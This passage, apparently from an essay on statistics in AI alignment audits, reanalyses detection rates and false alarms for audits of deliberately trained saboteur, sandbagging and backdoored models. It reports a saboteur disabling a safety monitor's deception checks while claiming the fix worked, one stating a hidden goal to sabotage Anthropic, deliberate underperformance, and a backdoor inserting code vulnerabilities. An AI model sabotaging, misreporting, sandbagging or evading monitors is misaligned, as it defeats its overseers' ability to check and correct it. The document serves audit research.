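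The transcripts are much better evidence than the binomial calculation that the researcher was not guessing. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur disabled the monitor's checks for deception and reported that the service was fixed. Another wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. For every saboteur, the researcher found several examples of overt sabotage and put the probability of sabotage above 97 percent. The binomial calculation uses none of this, because it counts each model only as a hit.

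The transcripts also help explain why the audit worked. By the rule of three in reverse, a model that commits overt sabotage in 1 percent of independent conversations has a 95 percent chance of doing so at least once in 300. If a model sabotages this openly, an agent that generates enough realistic coding tasks will therefore probably record some evidence of it, though someone still has to notice that evidence.

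By itself, the agent exposed only the blatant saboteur of the three, a detection rate of 1 in 3 with an interval of 0.8 to 91 percent. Its summaries of single conversations almost always flagged sabotage by the other two, but its overall report left this out. The average scores did not reveal it either, possibly because so many other conversations showed milder misbehaviour.

Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic. This is reasonable for models much like the three they trained, mainly because of the transcripts. But the trial supports a lower bound of only 37 percent on the detection rate, and even this assumes that the three outcomes were independent. All three saboteurs came from the same base model and learned by imitating a model instructed to sabotage. If the audit would always catch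 all three or miss all three, the trial amounts to one detection in one model, and the lower bound falls to 5 percent. Treutlein and colleagues also point out that they did not test saboteurs that act subtly throughout, hide their aims or recognise an audit.

They also conclude that the human was necessary. The human and the agent audited the same models, so the comparison depends only on the two models where their results differed. If neither were better, each of these two models would be equally likely to favour either side. The chance that both favour the same side is

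2 × (1/2)² = 0.5

This is the two-sided p-value of the exact McNemar test, which compares two methods on the same cases. The methods would have to differ on at least six models, all in the same direction, for it to fall below 0.05. The reason for the difference is more informative here than the p-value. The incriminating conversations were in the agent's files, and the researcher found them by reading those with the highest scores.

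The agent's score also depends on which model is used as the baseline. The benign test models behaved worse than Anthropic's released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have succeeded without help if its targets had been compared with the released model. But the two benign models would also have looked suspicious in that comparison, so the extra detections could have come with two false alarms.

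### Percentages without counts

Anthropic's earlier work on auditing agents has results in three different units. For the red-teaming agent, the unit is the planted behaviour. The agent uncovered seven of ten, which gives an interval of 35 to 93 percent and a one-sided lower bound of 39 percent. This result counts against a detection rate of 95 percent, at which three or more misses in ten would occur only 1.2 percent of the time, but it doesn't rule out 90 percent. The agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model and collects many suspicious ones that a person has to review, so the rate describes the agent and the reviewer together.

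A second agent builds tests for a behaviour that researchers name in advance. Anthropic reports that the agent could tell models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 percent of runs. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* supplies the missing count of ten models with five runs each, so the 88 percent is 44 of 50 runs. If the runs were independent, the Wilson interval would be 76 to 94 percent.

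The runs were probably not independent, because Anthropic writes that the failures mostly involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. If three models had two failures each, the correlation formula for grouped runs gives an effective sample size of about 29 and a Wilson interval of 72 to 96 percent. If one model had five of the six failures, the effective sample size is about 12 and the interval is 60 to 97 percent. A table of results by model would show how the failures were distributed.

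VentureBeat also reports that the ten models received their behaviours through system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. Writing instructions takes much less work than training models, so a team using this method could test 29 or more different behaviours.

Anthropic's third agent investigated the model from the 2025 auditing game and found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts, or 42 percent when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. Anthropic's summary doesn't give the number of attempts. If 42 percent means 5 of 12, the interval is 15 to 72 percent, but if it means 42 of 100, the interval is 32 to 52 percent. Either interval would apply only to that one objective. Anthropic had also used the same game to develop the agent, which may make the success rate too high.

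Readers of a percentage need to know its denominator and what the denominator counts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) sets out useful rules for this in tests of robots and software agents. Correlated actions within a test episode do not count as extra trials. An episode without a valid outcome uses part of the testing budget but provides no observation. A safety claim must also state which tasks and conditions the evidence covers.

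The rule about invalid episodes matters for audits because automated auditors can crash or run out of time. Suppose a team starts audits of 30 models with planted problems, finishes 27 and catches the problem in each. Reporting 27 of 27 gives a one-sided lower bound of 89.5 percent. If the three unfinished audits count as misses, the bound is 76.1 percent. The lower figure is safer, since audits of difficult models may be less likely to finish.

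### Audits that also suspected clean models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. One team built two sandbagging models and three benign ones, and another team tried to tell them apart. The builders gave some of the benign models odd habits that might look suspicious, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. Another was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so it performed poorly for its apparent size.

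To win, the auditors had to assign at least a 90 percent probability of sandbagging to each sandbagger and at most 50 percent to each benign model, and support every accusation with understandable evidence. In the first phase, which allowed 160 person-hours, they caught one of the two sandbaggers but suspected all three benign models. In the second phase, when they could also train the models, they caught the other sandbagger but became less confident that the first was sandbagging, and they still suspected two of the benign models.

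The detection rate in each phase was 1 of 2, with an interval of 1.3 to 99 percent. The two phases used the same models, so pooling them into 2 of 4 would be wrong. An earlier practice game had two simpler sandbaggers, and the auditors caught one of those too.

The false alarms are more informative. In the first phase, the auditors flagged all three benign models, which gives a one-sided lower bound of 37 percent on the false-alarm rate, at least for benign models built to look suspicious. Taylor and colleagues describe the second phase as worse than chance because the auditors classified only two of five models correctly. Random guessing would get two or fewer right half the time, so this result does not show that the auditors did worse than chance. It is enough to show that the audit was not a good one, since a method that classified each model correctly 90 percent of the time would get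 two or fewer right in less than 1 percent of games.

Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates. They are too few for a precise estimate, but the false-alarm count still supports a useful bound on the false-alarm rate.

The single hit in the first phase also depends on the rule for counting hits. Oak, the sandbagger that the auditors caught, underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges. The auditors put 75 percent probability on sandbagging in those challenges and 92 percent on sandbagging in a set of reasoning tasks, where Oak was doing its best. Oak counted as caught because their overall probability that it was sandbagging was 93 percent. Under a rule that required 90 percent on the test where the model underperformed, the result for the phase would have been 0 of 2.

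Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, show even more clearly how much the rule for counting a hit can matter. They trained a model to write secure code when it seemed to be working alone and to insert vulnerabilities when it seemed to be part of a group of AI agents. In each of ten runs, an AI auditor read 36 unlabelled outputs and reported whether the model had a hidden policy. It reported one in all ten runs, but also in nine of ten runs on the unmodified base model. When a hit required naming the correct trigger, the auditor succeeded in nine runs on the trained model and named that trigger in none of the runs on the base model.

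The second rule separates these two models very well. If both were equally likely to produce that answer, a gap of 9 to 0 would arise by chance about once in 8,000 trials. But with only one planted model, the lower bound on the detection rate for other models is 5 percent, and Wang and Mannby state that they have not measured that rate. Each sample also already included outputs from both kinds of setting, which made their auditor's task easier than that of a real auditor, who would have to think of testing both.

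*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) had an AI auditor describe a model's hidden quirk, or conclude that there was none, from a sample of the model's answers. With three answers per sample, the auditor's descriptions were at least partly right for 78 percent of samples from one group of models, the "students". With 50 answers per sample, its descriptions were exactly right for only 49 percent of samples from that group. Under two of the prompts, only about half of the samples from an untrained Llama model led the auditor to the correct conclusion that the model had no quirk. Those samples all came from one clean model, so they count as a single trial.

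Another way to test a method for false identifications is to check whether it can pick out the true behaviour from several candidates. Kane and colleagues did this with their five toy models, training 5 percent of each model's parameters on examples of each of the five hidden behaviours in turn. Four models readily learned their own hidden behaviour but not the others. The fifth, whose behaviour was to leave tasks unfinished, did not show this pattern. Four matches in five give a confidence interval of 28 to 99 percent, and random matching would produce at least four matches less than 1 percent of the time. The test does not require a clean model, but it works only if the true behaviour is among the candidates.

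### The published counts compared

The table counts each model or behaviour once, however many runs the researchers made. The rows for Wang and Mannby use the answer given in most of the ten runs. A dash means there is no separate count of clean models that the method wrongly flagged.

| Audit | Caught | Two-sided 95% interval | One-sided lower bound | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues, human with agent | 3 of 3 | 29 to 100% | 37% | 0 of 2 |
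| Treutlein and colleagues, agent alone | 1 of 3 | 0.8 to 91% | 1.7% | – |
| Anthropic, red-teaming agent | 7 of 10 | 35 to 93% | 39% | – |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase one | 1 of 2 | 1.3 to 99% | 2.5% | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase two | 1 of 2 | 1.3 to 99% | 2.5% | 2 of 3 |
| Wang and Mannby, any hidden policy | 1 of 1 | 2.5 to 100% | 5% | 1 of 1 |
| Wang and Mannby, correct trigger | 1 of 1 | 2.5 to 100% | 5% | 0 of 1 |
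| Kane and colleagues, toy models | 4 of 5 | 28 to 99% | 34% | – |
| Kane and colleagues, AuditBench models | 7 of 7 | 59 to 100% | 65% | – |

The highest lower bound, 65 percent, is for a method that started with examples related to the right behaviour and used models that had passed a screen. Kane and colleagues say they did not test it in a realistic audit. The tasks differ too much for the rows to be read as a ranking of methods. They include telling a saboteur from a benign model, naming an unknown behaviour and matching a model to one of five candidates.

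### A reporting form

A short form can give readers everything they need to check a detection rate. The right-hand column fills it in for the saboteur audit.

| Item | Human with agent, overt saboteurs |
|---|---|
| Audit method | One researcher, up to two hours, with an automated agent's conversations and reports |
| Independent planted models | 3 |
| How the researchers chose them | Built from one Claude model to cover different motives and training methods |
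| Hit rule | The researcher identifies the model as a saboteur |
| Hits | 3 |
| Runs per model | 1 complete audit |
| Unfinished or excluded audits | 0 |
| Interval method | Clopper-Pearson, 95 percent |
| One-sided lower bound | 37% |
| False alarms among clean models | 0 of 2 (one-sided upper bound 78%) |
| Number of models fixed in advance? | For the researchers to state |

The team that ran the trial should answer the last item yes or no, because readers cannot tell from a score of 3 of 3 whether the team planned to test three models or stopped after three successes. If the answer is no, the form should also give the stopping rule.

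If a paper states how the researchers built the models, readers can decide whether to count related ones, such as the three saboteurs, as fewer models. For a study with several runs per model, the form should come with a list of hits for each model so that readers can estimate the correlation between runs of the same model.

A "95 percent upper limit" can be either a one-sided bound or the upper end of a two-sided 95 percent interval. For an unwanted event that occurred in none of 20 tests, Singh gives an upper limit of 0.168, which matches the upper end of a two-sided interval. Zhu and Chang give 0.139 for the same count, which is a one-sided bound.

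If the auditor is automated, the description of the method should also explain how the researchers hid the answer from it. An auditor that can run code might find the planted flaw by inspecting the test software. Liu and Yang guarded against this in their clinical test by checking beforehand that flawed and clean models returned answers in the same form. They also saved every tool call, used a program to flag attempts to look inside the tool or the model, and read each flagged call.

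Consider a typical summary of the saboteur audit: "Our audit identified all three saboteurs without flagging either benign model, which suggests that it would catch a deployed model that was overtly sabotaging us." With the information from the form, it could read:

> One researcher working with an automated agent identified 3 of 3 models that we had trained to sabotage the company openly, and cleared 2 of 2 benign models. We built all five from the same base model and audited each once. If the three saboteurs are a random sample of overt saboteurs, the exact one-sided 95 percent lower bound on the detection rate is 37 percent. The upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 78 percent. The transcripts contain explicit sabotage by all three saboteurs, so the three identifications were not lucky guesses. We did not test models that hide their sabotage.

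An abstract has less room but can still give the counts and bounds: "3 of 3 overt saboteurs caught (95 percent lower bound 37 percent), with 0 false alarms out of 2 (upper bound 78 percent)."
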